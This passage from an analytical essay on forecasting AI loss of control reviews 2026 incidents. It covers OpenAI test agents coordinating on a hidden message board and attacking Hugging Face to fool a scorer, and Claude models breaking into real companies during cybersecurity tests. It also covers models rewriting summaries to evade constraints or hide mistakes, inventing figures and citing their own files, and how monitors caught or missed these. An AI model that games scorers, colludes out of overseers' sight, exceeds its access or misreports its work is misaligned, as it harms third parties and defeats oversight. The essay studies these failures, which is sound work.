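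The agents' reasons fit the prediction too. Within hours they had found a way to produce the hidden codes without breaking into anything. But they had also read a paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the codes. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face partly to steal solutions, but that their most important motive was to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

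But OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The attack could not have improved the agents' scores, and many had the right code days earlier. A forecaster who calculated the agents' incentives from the real scorer would have expected them to hand in the code and stop. To predict the attack, the forecaster would have had to know what the agents believed about the scorer. Bellot and colleagues found the same difficulty with internal models.

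Other behaviour doesn't fit the deduction at all. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Those that thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway had little to lose, but others had something to lose and still took the risk. If training had simply taught each agent to maximise its own score, these agents should have let another agent take the risk. Other agents read the message board, judged the attack unethical and refused to join. So the deduction explains the start of the cheating better than it explains what a large group of agents did next.

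OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the internal model and found that complex cheating had become more common during the run and that training had rewarded it. Tracking the rate of complex cheating at the time would have provided a warning specific to this model, which the general deduction could not do.

#### Coordination among hundreds of agents

Forecasters had considered that AI systems might work together. Carlsmith had distinguished between one powerful system and many acting at once, and secureainow's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that METR flagged the risk of "collusion" in its May report. But nobody seems to have made a dated forecast that hundreds of agents, in separate environments and with different tasks, would organise a joint attack.

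Testing agents one at a time would probably have missed the attack. Suppose each of 20,000 agents has a one in 10,000 chance of starting a message board. A forecaster who treats the agents as independent would expect about two to misbehave. But there is an 86% chance that at least one starts a board, and every agent that finds it is then in a new situation. At the height of the real attack, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of all the agents launched, and neither share could have been predicted from the other.

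This is a serious problem for forecasts based on elicitation probabilities, which usually treat each query as a separate draw. Here, one agent's answer became part of another agent's query. The LoC framework includes scenarios in which AI systems conspire, but none of its 13 aspects measures whether agents will seek one another out. The closest is persuasion. The framework's five motives also don't include pursuing a score.

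OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as an extension of authorised teamwork, in which it trains agents to share work through an approved tool. That explanation is plausible, but like the explanations of emergent misalignment, it came after the behaviour had been observed.

The agents' earlier behaviour was the best available basis for a forecast, and using it required no theory. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent left its first message for other agents on 12 May, three days before Wiblin recorded his video. An internal team noticed such messages and unauthorised internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the affected system, incidentally erasing the message board, and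 resumed testing, but the agents had a new one by 8 July.

Anyone who knew about the events of May and June could have predicted more unauthorised messages by assuming that July would be like June. The people who led the response on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its significance. Although they worked inside the company, they lacked access to the records, as forecasters outside it usually do.

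#### The effect of missing safeguards

After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would compromise the systems around it during ExploitGym. Adding ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. The agents' behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how often ChatGPT users will encounter anything similar, and good behaviour in ChatGPT would have been just as poor a guide to how the agents would act.

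OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but had not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The agents didn't need to evade those monitors, so the LoC score's E would have been irrelevant to this part of the failure. METR's question about opportunity addressed it directly.

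The incident was a temporary loss of control. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, began stopping the tests that day, and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

### Anthropic's four incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. It later found a fourth, the January case involving Opus 4.6. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The prompts described the tests as simulations with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open to Claude.

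- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed. It then used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It did so in four separate runs.
- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
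- The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after finding no way to abort its task.

The number of runs was small, but the rate depends heavily on what you divide by. Anthropic found the first three incidents, which involved six runs, by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, a rate of about 4 in 100,000. It later searched 481 million records of many kinds and found only the seven runs it already knew about, or about 1.5 in 100 million. When it recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. All three figures could be accurate. The 80% figure is the most useful for predicting what happens if someone repeats the mistake, and the lowest for estimating how often such a situation arises.

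Anthropic states that its pre-release tests "did not anticipate" the incidents. Those tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that looked partly simulated and partly real and could not be solved within the permitted limits. In terms of Bellot and colleagues' theorem, Anthropic's past records barely covered this condition.

The kind of misbehaviour was more predictable than its severity, because earlier models had shown milder forms of the same faults. Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' passwords to complete a task, and Claude Fable 5 had found excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business. A forecaster who expected new models to keep these faults would have been right about recklessness, but would have been unlikely to predict an attack on a security company. In its February report, Anthropic had also recognised the possibility of harm from mistakes in high-stakes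 situations, and of goals that appear only in some circumstances.

#### A revised explanation

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that the internet it could see was simulated, but its later assessment was harsher. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and varied the evidence it saw. When it was clearer that the targets were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

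Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. This is consistent with the deduction about scores, since a model that concludes "this is real" has to give up the point it would have scored. But although Anthropic found biased reasoning in training records, it did not become more common as training progressed, so the company doubts that its training tasks directly encourage it.

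The models never worked with other agents, pursued goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done. This agrees with the February claim that Anthropic's models lack dangerous goals of their own. But the models consistently pursued an ordinary goal in runs of about 10 to 34 hours, and that was enough to cause harm, regardless of what the "Hot Mess" experiments imply about consistent pursuit of wrong goals.

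The Mythos 5 case also shows how barriers can fail together. The model kept going because it believed that the targets were simulated. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed this incident because the reasoning led them to the same conclusion. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

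Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in about 30% of the recreated cases, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. In every such case the model first wrote that its surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about using these results to predict what the models would do to a real company. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks.

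The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing of Mythos 5. Anthropic left it out of this assessment and plans to study it separately, so the rates above don't include it.

### OpenAI's September reports

In September OpenAI published six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour, along with rules for disclosing future cases. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes them. OpenAI found 27 instances of an unreleased model rewriting the summaries it used to continue long tasks so that it could disregard its normal constraints. GPT-5.6 Sol altered summaries during training to cover up mistakes or misbehaviour. Another model, asked for a company's earnings, used access keys it had found exposed online and invented the figures when it still couldn't get them.

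In the fourth case, a user wanted a source for a fact about lake sizes. The model had found the answer with a program, so it uploaded its own file and cited it. This closely resembles calculator hacking, in which a model also made its work look like research. Both behaviours could satisfy a grader who checks for a source without reading it, as one would expect from the deduction about scores.

The remaining two cases involved agents sharing information through a software repository and a public file-hosting site. Together with the July attack, they are evidence that the message board was not an isolated event. OpenAI warns that the six reports do not show how often misalignment occurs, so they can't confirm or refute a forecast of its rate.

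### Risk ratings before and after

Anthropic has the longest series of ratings. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, published in October 2025, it described the risk of sabotage in almost the same words it used for Opus 4.6 four months later. The rating changed in August 2026, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains.

| Published | Assessor and subject | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
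| October 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | very low, not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | very low, not negligible |
| March 2026 | METR, the same model | agrees with Anthropic |
| May 2026 | METR, internal agents at four companies | small rogue deployments plausible, highly robust ones not |
| August 2026 | Anthropic, misalignment in high-stakes settings | raised from very low to low |

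Anthropic attributed the increase to the recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, but said its arguments "likely still support" the old rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* interprets this as a response to uncertainty rather than new evidence. That distinction is hard to maintain, because an attack that the pre-release tests did not predict is evidence about those tests, and the February argument had relied on them. The August rating also came before Anthropic published its harsher explanation of the incidents.

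In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls the August report a moderately positive update overall despite its worse rating, provided that Anthropic hasn't left out the worst. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, and had not expected the company to disclose them all.

In its account of the July attack, OpenAI says that AI abilities now make loss-of-control incidents possible. The company acted on this view by pausing some training, keeping its largest planned training run on hold, and requiring monitors on more of its tests. These costly decisions are better evidence that its assessment changed than a label would be.

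The 2026 incidents can't show whether Anthropic's ratings were right, because the ratings are about catastrophes and none occurred. Suppose "very low" meant a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per year and "low" meant 1 in 100. A year without a catastrophe would have a probability of 99.9% under "very low" and 99% under "low", so one such year is only very weak evidence for the lower rating. It would take many such years to tell which rating was right, and the models would have changed completely by then.

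METR's May forecast is easier to check because what it predicts can happen on a smaller scale. METR expected rogue deployments to become harder to remove within months. In July the agents replaced their message board almost as soon as OpenAI erased it, and they remained active for another 11 days before an alert led OpenAI to start shutting the tests down. This supports the direction of the forecast and fits METR's judgement that agents could not yet hold out against a determined response. The attack doesn't fully test that judgement, though, because the agents were trying to fool a scorer, not to keep themselves running. METR tentatively planned to repeat its assessment in late 2026.
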